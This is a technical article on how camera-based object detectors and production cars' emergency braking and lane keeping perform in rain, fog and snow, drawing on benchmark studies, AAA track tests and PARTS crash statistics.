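| Trucks | 41% | 51% | 50% | 57% | 77% |
| Buses | 44% | 17% | 61% | 66% | 83% |

In rain, YOLO11m missed 1,057 of 1,826 pedestrians. Its precision for pedestrians fell only from 0.75 to 0.72, so the rain mostly made it miss people and added few false detections. Rain affected car detection much less, perhaps because cars are larger and BDD100K has about eight times as many cars as people to learn from. Some other results are based on very few objects, since the night images contain only 22 trucks and the foggy ones only 23 buses.

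Faster R-CNN missed fewer pedestrians in rain (52%), but about 72% of the pedestrians it reported were not there, and 74% of its boxes for cars were wrong. A braking system could not act on these detections without a much higher confidence threshold, which would make the detector miss many more objects.

A miss rate of 58% is an average across pedestrians, some of whom are close and easy to find in every frame and some of whom are hard to find in any. The ACDC images don't show whether a detector misses the same pedestrian repeatedly, because Sakaridis and colleagues chose images at least 20 seconds or 50 m apart. A tracker would recover a pedestrian whom the detector misses now and then, but not one whom it misses in every frame.

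### Confidence scores that stay honest while misses rise

About 80% of the boxes that a detector scores at 0.8 should be correct. To check this, Mahin and colleagues grouped each detector's boxes into bands by confidence score and compared the average score in each band with the share of boxes that were correct. If the average score is 0.8 and 70% of the boxes are correct, the gap is 0.1. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap across bands, weighted by the number of boxes in each.

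The error stayed at or below about 0.02 in every condition for the three YOLO models. YOLO11m's fell slightly, from 0.021 in clear weather to 0.016 in rain. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 0.20 to 0.28 in rain, and DETR's rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. Faster R-CNN's scores in rain were almost certainly too high, since most of its boxes were wrong.

Mahin and colleagues interpret the YOLO figures as showing that the models' confidence is reliable in bad weather. That holds for the boxes these models report, but a pedestrian without a box has no score and is left out of the calculation. YOLO11m could therefore miss more people in rain and still have a lower calibration error. Score bands with more boxes also count for more, so a large number of low-scoring boxes can keep the overall error low even if scores match accuracy poorly among the few high-scoring boxes that would trigger braking.

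### Why fog looked almost harmless

Four of the five detectors lost practically nothing in fog, which is hard to reconcile with the physics. Part of the explanation is that mAP gives each class the same weight, so the 23 buses in the foggy images count as much as the 2,134 cars. YOLO11m found about 19 of the 23 buses, and its average precision for buses rose from 0.62 to 0.69. Its mean over all four classes rose slightly in fog, but it falls by about 2% if buses are excluded.

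The losses were larger for pedestrians. Average precision for people fell by 9 to 13% in all five detectors, and the share YOLO11m missed rose from 45% to 55%. The foggy images contained only 238 pedestrians, but if each is an independent case, a ten-point difference is about three times what chance would typically produce.

The results for trucks show how a detector's mAP can rise while it misses more objects. In fog, the share of trucks that YOLO11m missed rose from 41% to 51%, yet its average precision for trucks increased from 0.63 to 0.66. It reported fewer trucks, but its precision rose from 0.67 to more than 0.82. Average precision is calculated across all confidence thresholds, and over that range the gain in precision outweighed the additional missed trucks.

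The comparison also mixes the effect of fog with differences between the two sets of images. BDD100K comes mostly from American roads. Sakaridis and colleagues filmed in Switzerland with a GoPro action camera, which they mounted behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow. The clear test images contain about 11 cars each and the foggy ones about four, so the clear images probably include more small and half-hidden cars. Fog may have made each car harder to detect while the emptier scenes made it easier.

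Sakaridis and colleagues kept only stretches of video with intense fog, but they did not measure how dense it was. The official definition of fog covers any visibility below 1 km, and when visibility is 500 m, an object 50 m away keeps 74% of its contrast. If much of the ACDC fog was this thin, the formula predicts a small loss.

The count of missed objects also excludes any that the annotators couldn't identify. They first marked what they recognised in the foggy image, then used the original video and a clear photograph of the same place to identify the rest. They left anything still unclear unlabelled. The photograph came from another drive, so it could help them identify a building or a kerb but not a pedestrian who was there only in the fog. If the video didn't show that pedestrian clearly either, nobody labelled them, and the detector's failure to find them does not count as a miss.

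The same doubts apply to rain and snow, where the measured losses could be either too small or too large. Most of the detectors scored slightly better on cars in snow than on cars on clear American roads, which suggests that cars are easier to detect in the Swiss scenes and that the measured 6 to 15% loss for cars in rain is too small. Scores for buses fell 51 to 68% in rain, but that may be because Swiss buses look unlike those in the training images. Mahin and colleagues also list 1,661 rain images without explaining why the 2021 ACDC release has only 1,000, of which 500 have public labels. Testing the detectors on the clear photographs that ACDC pairs with its bad-weather images would separate the effect of the weather from that of the country and the camera.

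### The same scenes with fog added

To isolate the effect of fog, researchers add fog of a known density to clear scenes and change nothing else. The labels stay complete because people or software made them from the clear scenes. According to *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026), collections of real driving images typically don't record visibility, which makes them unsuitable for controlled tests.

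The team behind *FogDrive* generated its scenes in the driving simulator CARLA and tested a YOLOv8m detector trained on clear images, using 7,188 frames at each fog density. The objects were vehicles up to 100 m away. Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, added fog to 4,800 real images from Waymo, the robotaxi company, and tested a YOLOv12m detector on objects within the same distance. The table shows the share of objects missed, with Chaar and Weidl's values of β converted to visibility ranges:

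| Visibility range | *FogDrive*, simulated vehicles | Chaar and Weidl, real images with added fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 38% | 64% |
| 165 m | 44% | – |
| 100 m | 56% | 72% |
| 50 m | 75% | 80% |
| 33 m | – | 88% |
| 25 m | – | 92% |

The two columns differ widely in clear air. Chaar and Weidl shrank their images to a third of their width, which makes distant objects very hard to find even on a clear day. The relative losses from fog are more similar. At a visibility range of 100 m, fog removed 29% of the detections that the *FogDrive* detector made in clear air, and 24% of those in the Waymo images. At 50 m, the losses were 59% and 46%.

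These results help explain the ACDC figures. At a visibility range of 165 m, already thick fog for a driver, the *FogDrive* detector missed only 44% of vehicles instead of 38%. Images taken in somewhat thinner fog could therefore show almost no loss for cars. The loss grows quickly once the visibility range drops below the distance to the objects the detector has to find.

Both experiments have weaknesses. Half of the *FogDrive* scenes are at night, when the standard fog formula fits poorly. The Waymo images came without a distance for every pixel, so Chaar and Weidl estimated distances with a network they had developed on street images from another collection, Cityscapes. If the network underestimated a car's distance, the software added too little fog in front of the car. They also made the fog pure white everywhere, which is brighter than most real fog.

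The averages in the table mix near and far objects. In fog with 50 m visibility, no detector could be expected to find a car 90 m away. Whether that miss matters depends on speed, because on a wet road an automatic system needs about 91 m to stop from 100 km/h but only about 26 m from 50 km/h. At 50 km/h, most of the missed vehicles may be too far away to matter yet.

### How far away a car disappears

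Rothmeier and Huber (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Object Detection Algorithms Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, measured how distance affects detection in fog made of real droplets. Their indoor test hall in Ingolstadt, Germany, can produce fog with a visual range as short as 20 m. A dummy car on a motorised platform started 1 m from an automotive camera and drove away at 20 km/h for 50 m. They filmed five runs in clear air and five in dense fog, and labelled 2,200 frames by hand. The detectors were trained on everyday photographs, with no special training for fog.

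In clear air, every detector found the car almost without fail. In fog, the results were very different:

| Detector | Average precision, clear air | Average precision, dense fog |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, short training | 0.999 | 0.807 |
| RetinaNet, long training | 0.997 | 0.515 |
| Faster R-CNN, short training | 0.998 | 0.728 |
| Faster R-CNN, long training | 0.992 | 0.526 |
| SSD-512 | 0.983 | 0.361 |
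| YOLOv3-416 | 0.996 | 0.181 |

The detectors' scores in clear air did not predict their scores in fog. RetinaNet and YOLOv3 scored almost the same in clear air, but in fog RetinaNet's score was more than four times as high as YOLOv3's. Longer training made both RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN worse in fog. Rothmeier and Huber suspect that the longer-trained versions had adapted too closely to sharp, high-contrast images. That is plausible, but they compared only two pairs of networks on one object.

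The platform moved about 23 cm between frames, so distances can be estimated from the frame numbers. The SSD detectors' confidence started to fall at about 15 m, and they no longer detected the car after about 29 m. The other detectors' confidence started to fall at about 24 m, and for most of them it was near zero by about 45 m. The two researchers could still see the car clearly in the recordings up to about 35 m. They knew it was there, so this is weak evidence that people see farther in fog than detectors do, but it shows that the images still contained usable information when the detectors' confidence was already falling.

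In the foggy runs, SSD missed the car in all of roughly the last 100 frames, which is more than four seconds in a row. The tracker described earlier, which gives up after nine missed frames, would have lost it. If the car had been approaching through the fog, SSD would not have detected it until it was about 29 m away, much too late to stop from 100 km/h.

Most detectors placed their boxes accurately for as long as they detected the car. For RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and SSD, the overlap with the hand-drawn box stayed above 0.8, and only YOLOv3's boxes became less accurate with distance. Studies of drone detection in synthetic fog found a similar pattern. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), the average overlap of the remaining boxes stayed at about 0.75 through ten levels of fog, although the detector's confident correct detections had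 almost disappeared by the fourth. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) reports that recall dropped much more sharply than precision. A drone against the sky is a simpler scene than a street, but the consequence for a car is the same. The remaining boxes look normal, and the detector's output doesn't show that other objects have been missed.

### Raising the intensity until detection fails

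Benchmarks with a few fixed weather levels show how much performance a detector loses at each level, but not the intensity at which it starts to fail. Pettersen and Zhu (2026) measured that intensity in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*. They used software to add fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, extra brightness or darkness to 100 ordinary images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from a general photo collection. They raised the intensity from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5%, compared the detector's output at each step with its output for the original image, and stopped when the class changed or the box no longer overlapped enough. The intensity at that step is the image's first failure coefficient, and a detector's score is the average over all 100 images.

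| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Mean of these three | Mean of all seven conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 70% | 62% | 37% | 56% | 71.9% |
| YOLOv11s | 61% | 40% | 15% | 39% | 43.5% |
| YOLOv5s | 59% | 39% | 19% | 39% | 43.0% |
| Detectron2 | 54% | 40% | 13% | 36% | 39.6% |

Faster R-CNN had clearly the highest score, 71.9%, but largely because it coped well with changes in lighting. Extra brightness never made it fail, and darkness made it fail only at 98.8% intensity on average. Its mean for the three kinds of weather alone was 56%. The newer YOLO model was hardly better than the older one overall and did worse in snow.

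Pettersen and Zhu propose using the scores as safety limits, so that Faster R-CNN would count as unreliable in fog above 70%. But the scores are averages, which make poor limits because the detector fails on many images in much lighter fog. For Faster R-CNN in fog, the standard deviation is 18 percentage points. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, the limit would have to be about 40% for 95% of images to pass. For the YOLO models, whose results vary more from image to image, it would be below 20%.

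The percentages also have no fixed meaning outside the software. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that nobody has matched 70% fog to a visibility range or 40% rain to millimetres per hour. Readers can therefore use the scores to rank detectors within one kind of weather, but not to conclude that snow is worse than fog, because the two scales aren't comparable.

The snow results are doubtful even for ranking. For all four detectors, confidence fell sharply between 0 and 2.5% snow, then slowly rose as the snow increased. Real snowfall has no such effect, so the drop must come from the way the software draws snow. Because the search stops at the first failure, a detector that failed at 2.5% but would have passed at 10% gets the lower score. Rain caused similar jumps at about 40% and 60%. Only fog produced the expected smooth decline.

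The test also follows only the object the detector recognises best in each image. This is often a large, close vehicle, which makes the detector look more robust than it would be for a distant pedestrian. But if weather changes which of two cars gets the highest score, the test can record a failure even though the detector still finds both.

In a second experiment, Pettersen and Zhu tested whether training on artificial weather changes the point at which a detector fails. They used four versions of a YOLOv5s detector that a student racing team at Oxford Brookes University had built to find traffic cones. The version without weather training scored 83.9% over the seven conditions. The first retrained version scored 89.6%, but two later versions with more training scored slightly lower than that.

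Retraining helped most with sun flare, where the score rose from 65% to 92.5%, and with brightness, where the retrained versions no longer failed at any level. Scores in rain and darkness rose by only 2 to 5 points, and fog showed no consistent trend. In snow, even the best retrained version scored 69.7%, below the original's 72.4%, which shows that training for one condition can make a detector worse in another. The size of these changes may not carry over to roads, because cones on a racetrack are an easy target, as the high starting score suggests.

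Faster R-CNN also did well in the fog hall and had the smallest relative losses in the ACDC test. It therefore kept more of its clear-weather performance than the YOLO models in three experiments with different images and weather. This is likely because it examines each candidate region separately, which may help with faint objects. However, it also produced many false reports in the ACDC test, which Pettersen and Zhu's score for a single object does not measure.

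### What synthetic weather leaves out

Researchers have been adding artificial weather to clear images for several years. In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues built an early benchmark for winter driving, which according to Pettersen and Zhu applied various kinds of image corruption to existing test sets. That same year, Halder and colleagues published software that renders rain and fog from physical models. In 2021, Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues tested a YOLOv3 detector on both artificial and real weather in *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions*.

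Researchers used Halder's software to add artificial rain and fog to the German KITTI images, all of which show good weather. The detector's mean average precision (mAP) fell from 77.5% on the original images to 69% with rain, a relative loss of 11%, and to 34.2% with fog, a relative loss of 56%. Fog also reduced average precision for pedestrians from 67.3% to 23.1%. In real rain from another collection, nuScenes, mAP was 60.2%, compared with 66.8% by day, a relative loss of 10%.

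The near-equal losses in artificial and real rain are probably a coincidence rather than evidence that the software simulates rain accurately. The KITTI detector was trained without rainy images, while almost a quarter of the nuScenes training images were rainy, so the nuScenes figure leaves out much of the effect of domain shift. That may also help explain why it is so much smaller than the 19 to 35% that Mahin and colleagues measured with detectors trained only on clear days. Their change of country and camera also contributed to the difference. A carmaker that trains on rainy images should expect losses closer to Mirza's figure than to Mahin's, at least in rain similar to that in its training images.

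For fog, the gap between real and artificial images is much wider: 0 to 3% in ACDC's real images and 56% in KITTI's artificial ones. Much of this gap is due to the density of the fog. Mirza and colleagues show an example with a visibility of 20 m, which is rare on the road. A fog test is therefore almost useless unless it states the visibility range, because a carmaker could get nearly any result by choosing the density.

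Software that adds fog to a finished photograph also leaves out much of what happens to a real camera. The scene keeps the light of a clear day, with sharp shadows under the cars. The camera does not readjust its exposure, and no moisture gathers on the glass. The omissions are more serious for rain, because they include water on the windscreen, spray and reflections on the road. Each omission makes artificial weather easier for detectors than real weather. Very dense or badly drawn effects have the opposite effect, as with the artificial snow that disturbed all four detectors at its lowest setting.

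Real images contain all of these effects, but in unknown amounts, and their labels are incomplete where the weather is worst. Artificial fog is therefore better for measuring how losses grow as fog thickens, since the scene stays the same and the labels include objects that the fog hides completely. Real images are better for measuring the total loss on a rainy road, although part of that loss may come from a different country or camera.

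None of these experiments tested the detector of a car on sale, so the percentages above don't give the miss rate of any particular car. They indicate how strongly weather affects a detector and which objects it misses first. Carmakers train their detectors on far more images, including many in bad weather, and can combine several frames before deciding that an object is present.

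## How do complete cars with driver assistance perform in bad weather?

A car can perform better in rain than its pedestrian detector does on rainy photographs. The tracker bridges short gaps in detection, a radar may detect the same obstacle, and the braking function acts only in the last few seconds, when the obstacle is close and large in the image. The car can also perform worse than its detector, because even after a correct detection it may not stop in time if the tyres can't grip.

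Engineers test complete cars by driving them at dummy targets on a track, and statisticians compare the crash records of cars with and without automatic emergency braking (AEB). The track tests involve only a few cars, while the crash records cover millions but include little detail about the weather.

### Water on the windscreen

AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested four 2020 crossovers for *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021): a Buick Enclave, a Hyundai Santa Fe, a Toyota RAV4 and a Volkswagen Tiguan. A pump in the car fed a nozzle that sprayed one litre of water a minute over the windscreen, while the wipers ran at a medium setting. If all the water lands on a windscreen of about 1.3 m², this is roughly the amount the glass would collect at the test speeds in rain of 25 mm per hour. AAA describes its test conditions as moderate.

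In the braking test, each car approached a soft dummy of a small hatchback standing in its lane in daylight, at 25 or 35 mph (40 or 56 km/h). Adaptive cruise control held the speed, and the driver did not intervene. The engineers planned four runs for each condition and stopped after two if both ended in substantial impacts. They repeated the test with a dry windscreen on which they had stamped spots of dirt and insect remains in front of the camera. Afterwards they learned that the Tiguan's emergency braking uses only radar, so they left out its braking results. The table shows how often the other three cars hit the dummy:

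| Car | Speed | Clean and dry | Water | Dirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Buick Enclave | 35 mph | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 35 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4 | 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4 | 35 mph | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

AAA reports collisions in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph with water on the windscreen, compared with 0% and 17% with a clean, dry windscreen. The 17% at 25 mph represents two collisions in 12 planned runs, but the engineers drove only ten of them.

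The cars differed more than these averages show. The Santa Fe never hit the dummy, the Enclave did no worse with water than without, and the RAV4 had five of the six collisions with water. At 35 mph, the three cars together had four collisions in 12 runs with water and two in 12 without. This is weak evidence that water increased collisions, because a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in three. The RAV4 alone had five collisions in six wet runs and none in eight dry ones, a result that would arise by chance about once in 330 times.

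The cars had no collisions in 24 runs with a dirty windscreen, a better result than with a clean one. The dirt is unlikely to have helped. AAA suggests that 35 mph is close to the highest speed at which these systems can avoid a collision, so the difference between a light collision in one run and a narrow stop in the next may mean very little. The spots of dirt were also fairly sparse, and the engineers did not test a denser layer.

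### What went wrong in the RAV4

At 25 mph, the RAV4 warned its driver about 24 m from the dummy with water on the glass and 23 m without. At 35 mph, both distances were about 39 m. The water therefore did not simply stop the car's camera from seeing the dummy until it was too late. The other two cars' average warning distances changed by less than 20 cm.

The RAV4's problems in the wet came after the warning, when it had to brake. In the first wet run at 25 mph (40 km/h), it started to brake 18 m from the dummy, as it did in the dry, but its deceleration was about a quarter lower and it hit the dummy at 19 km/h. In the second, it did not brake until it was 7 m away and hit the dummy at 12 km/h. At 35 mph (56 km/h), it hit the dummy at 5, 6 and 36 km/h. The two slower impacts may not mean much, since the car had stopped only 10 to 23 cm short of the dummy in the dry. Before the 36 km/h impact,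 the car began braking at the usual distance but lost only about a third of its speed.

AAA did not investigate the cause. The system may have detected the dummy and then lost it, or its detection confidence may have dropped during the approach. Toyota's system combines the camera with a radar. The spray did not touch the radar, so a clear radar signal was evidently not enough to guarantee a stop. Braking software often brakes hard only when both sensors detect an obstacle, because radar also picks up bridges and metal covers in the road. In such a car, braking can weaken when the camera loses the obstacle, even if the radar still detects it.

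Carmakers combine sensors in different ways, so results for one arrangement are a poor guide to another. Many carmakers, including Toyota, use camera and radar together for emergency braking. Subaru's EyeSight has long relied on a pair of cameras. Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in 2021, and NHTSA has been investigating its driver-assistance software over crashes in poor visibility.

The experiment isolates the camera's view through wet glass with the wipers running. No rain fell between the car and the dummy, and Autonomous Vehicle International noted that the water did not reach the road or the tyres. The test therefore left out the reduced visibility of distant objects in heavy rain, the spray from other vehicles and the longer braking distance on a wet road.

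The test also couldn't show whether the camera's range had shortened. AAA counted the dummy as detected when the car issued its warning, and the car was never more than 46 m from the dummy at that point. If water had cut the distance at which the camera first detected the dummy from 90 m to 60 m, the measurements would have been the same. That loss would matter at 100 km/h on a wet road, where a car needs far more than 60 m to stop.

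### Lane keeping

Water on the windscreen impaired steering in more cars than it impaired braking. AAA drove all four cars at 45 mph (72 km/h) along a lane about 580 m long, with lane keeping switched on and the driver's hands resting lightly on the wheel. The cars crossed a lane marking in 11 of the 16 wet runs (69%). The Tiguan left the lane in all four of its wet runs and the RAV4 in two.

AAA gives no matching figure for dry glass, so the 69% does not measure how much of the problem the water caused. The RAV4 also left the lane in one of its four dry runs. The Enclave swung from side to side in both conditions, but more widely and more often with water. The Santa Fe drifted left at first in the wet runs, then steered much as it had in the dry ones.

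Lane keeping probably suffered in more cars because it relies on the camera alone, since radar can't detect paint on a flat road. In the Tiguan, for example, emergency braking did not use the camera at all, while the steering assistance failed in every wet run.

### Tests in real rain and snow

Spraying the windscreen makes a test repeatable but reproduces little of the weather. A climate chamber can produce rain or fog, but most are too short for a car to reach a steady speed, approach the target and brake, which takes several hundred metres. Rahman, Liu and colleagues therefore waited for natural weather (*ADAS Reliability against Weather Conditions*, 2023). They ran the same AEB tests with two cars in sunshine, under cloud, in rain, in persistent snowfall and on snow-covered asphalt, by day and by night, and used the sunny runs as the baseline.

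Rahman and colleagues recorded the distance to the target when the system recognised an imminent collision and when the car began to brake, and whether the car avoided the collision. These measurements help to distinguish detection problems from poor tyre grip. If falling snow shortens the first distance, the sensors or the software are at fault. If both distances stay the same and the car still hits the target, the road was too slippery. Snowfall varies, so another team can't repeat a run exactly, and two cars can't represent the market. The researchers present the work as a basis for designing better tests.

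ITS International's *AVs and poor weather bad mix* describes another outdoor trial, with five production vehicles. Over two test periods, drivers tried following another vehicle and keeping to a lane with ice on the sensors, in falling rain, in blowing snow and in sun glare. In the second period they added salt brine, snow-covered sensors, and lane lines partly or fully hidden by snow. The article lists snow and ice on the road, and even water in a pothole, as problems for the vehicles' perception. The trial covered many more winter effects than a spray nozzle can, including those on the road itself.

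Official ratings have only begun to move towards testing in bad weather. Since January 2026, Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, has added variations to its crash-avoidance tests, which *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* calls robustness layers. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* describes a track study of these layers in which the only environmental conditions were night and visual clutter.

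### Estimating prevented crashes from police records

The largest American studies estimate how many crashes automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents by using a second kind of crash as a baseline, which avoids the need for mileage data. Comparing crashes per car could mislead, because owners of newer cars may drive more, or in different places.

These studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA share data and the not-for-profit MITRE Corporation analyzes it. For *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), nine carmakers supplied data on the factory-installed equipment of 98 million vehicles. MITRE matched this data with police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million of the vehicles had been in crashes between 2016 and 2023.

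The analysts then counted two roles in rear-end crashes. AEB should make a car less likely to run into the one ahead, but should make little difference to how often someone else runs into it from behind. How often a car is struck therefore indicates how much it is on the road in traffic. If S is the number of striking cars and C the number of struck cars, the estimated benefit is

effectiveness = 1 − (S₁/C₁) / (S₀/C₀),

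where 1 stands for cars with AEB and 0 for cars without it. Suppose cars with AEB struck others 300 times and were struck 600 times, while cars without it struck others 1,000 times and were struck 1,000 times. The ratios are 0.5 and 1, so the estimated reduction is 50%. In practice the analysts use a regression that also adjusts for factors such as the driver's age, the speed limit and the light.

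Using struck cars as the baseline can make AEB look more effective than it is. If AEB makes a car brake so abruptly that the driver behind can't stop, the crash adds to the number of struck cars. This could matter most on wet roads, where the driver behind needs more room. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) defends the method by citing a separate comparison that used recorded mileage.

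PARTS estimated that AEB prevented 49% of front-to-rear crashes across all weather, and that this share rose from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023. The increase depends partly on the assumption that the trend among older cars without AEB continued, because so few recent cars lack AEB that the analysts had to extend that trend to estimate how such cars would have fared. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found a 43% reduction for pickup trucks, also averaged over all weather, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*.

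### How much of the benefit remains in bad weather

In its study of injury crashes, PARTS found that automatic emergency braking (AEB) was less effective in bad weather and on roads that were not dry, both in front-to-rear crashes overall and in those with moderate or worse injuries. To compare weather conditions, the analysts let the estimated effect of AEB differ between them and checked whether the fit improved enough to justify the more complicated model. They found no clear difference for fatal and serious crashes, but only 1,064 of the striking cars in those crashes had AEB, too few to rule out a difference.

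PARTS's earlier announcement, *Largest Government-Automaker Study Shows Forward Collision Warning and Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022), was more positive, reporting that AEB continued to perform well even when the weather was not ideal. The two findings are compatible, since a system can perform well in rain and still perform better in the dry. The later studies also used nearly three times as much data, and the analysts' test for differences is deliberately cautious, so it can easily miss a difference in a small data set.

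AEB can prevent a smaller percentage of crashes in rain than in dry weather and still prevent more crashes per kilometre. Suppose, with invented figures, that cars without AEB have 100 rear-end crashes in dry weather and 200 over the same distance in rain, because drivers see less and need longer to stop. If AEB prevents 50% of the dry-weather crashes and 40% of those in rain, it prevents 50 crashes in dry weather and 80 in rain. The percentage measures only how well AEB works when a driver is about to hit something, and rain can make that happen more often.

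The evidence for pedestrians is much weaker. PARTS estimated that pedestrian AEB reduced injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5%, with a margin of error from 3.6% to 13.2%. The analysts found no difference by weather, but the overall effect was so small that they would have been unlikely to detect one. Detectors also miss pedestrians more easily than other objects in rain, so the good results for rear-end crashes don't show how well pedestrian AEB works in heavy rain.

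### Why the average hides the heaviest rain

A police officer may tick "rain" for a drizzle and for a cloudburst. Light and moderate rain are much more common than the kind in which a driver can barely see the car ahead, so they dominate any average. The figures below are invented to show the effect:

| Rain | Crashes without AEB | Share that AEB prevents | Crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 700 | 50% | 350 |
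| Moderate | 250 | 36% | 90 |
| Heaviest | 50 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 44% | 440 |

The system in this example prevents 44% of crashes in rain overall, but none in the heaviest rain. If it also prevented half of the crashes in the heaviest rain, the average would rise only to 46.5%. The average therefore can't show whether AEB fails in extreme rain. The same problem applies to dense fog, which is rarer than rain and accounts for few of the crashes in any bad-weather category.

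The RAV4's results fit this pattern on a smaller scale. An average across car models can look good even if one model brakes poorly through wet glass, and the PARTS estimates do not separate camera-only cars from those that also use radar. The estimates also exclude Teslas, the best-known camera-only cars, because Tesla is not a member of the partnership.

### When the tyres set the limit

The newest study, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), examined which crashes still happen to cars with AEB. It covered 495,253 front-to-rear crashes and calculated what share of the striking cars had AEB in each condition. Cars with AEB were overrepresented in crashes on wintry and other slippery surfaces, crashes on curves and crashes involving older drivers.

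A higher share of AEB-equipped cars among the striking cars suggests that AEB helps less. For example, suppose a third of the cars in traffic have AEB, whatever the road surface. If AEB halves their crashes on dry roads, they make up 20% of the striking cars there. If it has no effect on snow, they make up 33% there. But the share could also be higher on snow if owners of newer cars are more willing to drive in it. PARTS stresses that its findings are associations and that the study did not directly measure effectiveness.

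Automatic braking would help less on snow even if the camera worked perfectly. In the AAA test at 35 mph, the Santa Fe started to brake about 24 m from the dummy and stopped with more than a metre to spare. On packed snow, with a deceleration of perhaps 2.5 m/s², it would need 49 m to stop. Braking from the same point, it would hit the dummy at about 40 km/h. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 5 m/s², it would need 24 to 25 m, which leaves no margin.

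The crash data can't show how much of the loss in performance comes from the camera and how much from the tyres. Rain usually comes with a wet road, and PARTS tested weather and road surface separately, so the result for each may partly reflect the effect of the other. A braking function that estimated the grip and braked earlier could recover some of the loss on slippery roads, but only if the camera or radar detected the obstacle from farther away, which is harder in falling snow.

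The records also list only factory-installed equipment, so PARTS had no information on whether AEB was switched on or working at the time of a crash. It therefore counted a car whose AEB had shut down because snow covered the camera the same way as a car whose AEB was running but missed the vehicle ahead.

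## Does the system notice when its cameras can no longer see well?

Carmakers add degradation detection, which is meant to detect when the car's own sensing has become unreliable and then warn the driver, slow the car or switch the feature off. If snow covers the camera, for example, the car can switch off emergency braking and alert the driver. Without such detection, emergency braking may stay on but miss the vehicle ahead, and the driver gets no warning that it isn't working.

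### Why a miss is silent

For every frame, the detector produces a list of objects. The list is empty when the road is empty and also when fog hides a stopped car, so the braking function receives the same input in both cases.

An empty list is weaker evidence of a clear road when the detector is missing more objects. Suppose, with invented figures, that one stretch of road in 1,000 has a stopped car in the lane. If the detector misses 5% of such cars, an empty list lowers the chance that a car is there to about 1 in 20,000. If it misses 75%, the chance is still about 1 in 1,300. In the Ingolstadt fog hall, the SSD detectors no longer found the dummy car beyond about 29 m, so an empty list past that distance would have left the chance at 1 in 1,000.

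A braking function that receives only the list has to treat all three cases alike. To tell them apart, it needs an estimate of the current miss rate from another source.

Confidence scores look like such an estimate, but they describe only the boxes that exist. The invented figures below are for a detector that gives every box a score of 0.9:

| | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians present | 100 | 100 |
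| Boxes reported | 80 | 20 |
| Correct boxes | 72 | 18 |
| Share of boxes that are correct | 90% | 90% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrians missed | 28 | 82 |

The scores match the accuracy of the boxes perfectly in both columns, but the detector misses almost three times as many pedestrians in fog. YOLO11m's results in rain follow the same pattern. A car on the road also has no hand-drawn labels to compare its boxes with, so it cannot check its calibration while driving.

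A falling confidence score can serve as a warning only while the detector still draws a box around the object. In the fog hall, most detectors' confidence in the dummy fell as it drove away. A system following a car into fog could register a similar decline as the gap grows. A system approaching a stopped car in fog has no score to monitor until the car is already close.

### Estimating visibility from the road

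The most direct check on fog is to measure how quickly contrast fades with distance. Lane markings suit this because paint and the asphalt beside it are equally far away. Fog adds the same airlight to both, so it cancels out when the software subtracts one brightness from the other. What remains is the clear-air difference multiplied by e^(−βd). If the difference is Δ₁ at distance d₁ and Δ₂ at a greater distance d₂, then

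β = ln(Δ₁/Δ₂) / (d₂ − d₁).

Suppose the paint is 60 brightness steps brighter than the asphalt at 10 m and 33 steps brighter at 30 m. That gives a β of about 0.03 per metre, or a visibility range of 100 m. The car could then look up how its detector performs in fog that thick.

The formula assumes that the paint is equally bright at both distances. If the marking at 30 m is worn and a third fainter than the one at 10 m, the formula gives a visibility range of about 150 m even on a clear day. Software can avoid this error by following a single marking as the car approaches it. Ding and colleagues used pairs of images from two cameras in their 2025 work on real fog. The offset between two cameras also gives the distance to other objects, so such a method can work without painted markings.

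Other errors are harder to avoid. The estimate covers only the air between the car and the farthest marking it uses, so a car in clear air gets no warning of a fog bank 100 m ahead. A lorry in front hides the distant markings, leaving only near ones to measure, and snow covers the markings. At night the car's own headlights light the fog unevenly, so the daytime formula no longer applies.

This check can miss glare. Sunlight scattered in the lens or on a dirty windscreen adds roughly the same brightness to the paint and the asphalt, so it cancels out as airlight does, and the formula can return a clear-air result even when the camera sees very little. Software has to detect glare in other ways, such as counting the pixels at the top of the brightness scale.

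### Finding dirt, drops and ice

A mark on the windscreen stays on the same pixels while the road scene moves past, so software can find it by comparing frames over several seconds and picking out areas that hardly change. A neural network trained on pictures taken through dirty glass can also recognise blurred patches in a single frame, even when the car is standing still. Both methods suit mud, ice, packed snow and large drops, which the car can try to clear with the wipers, the washer or a heater.

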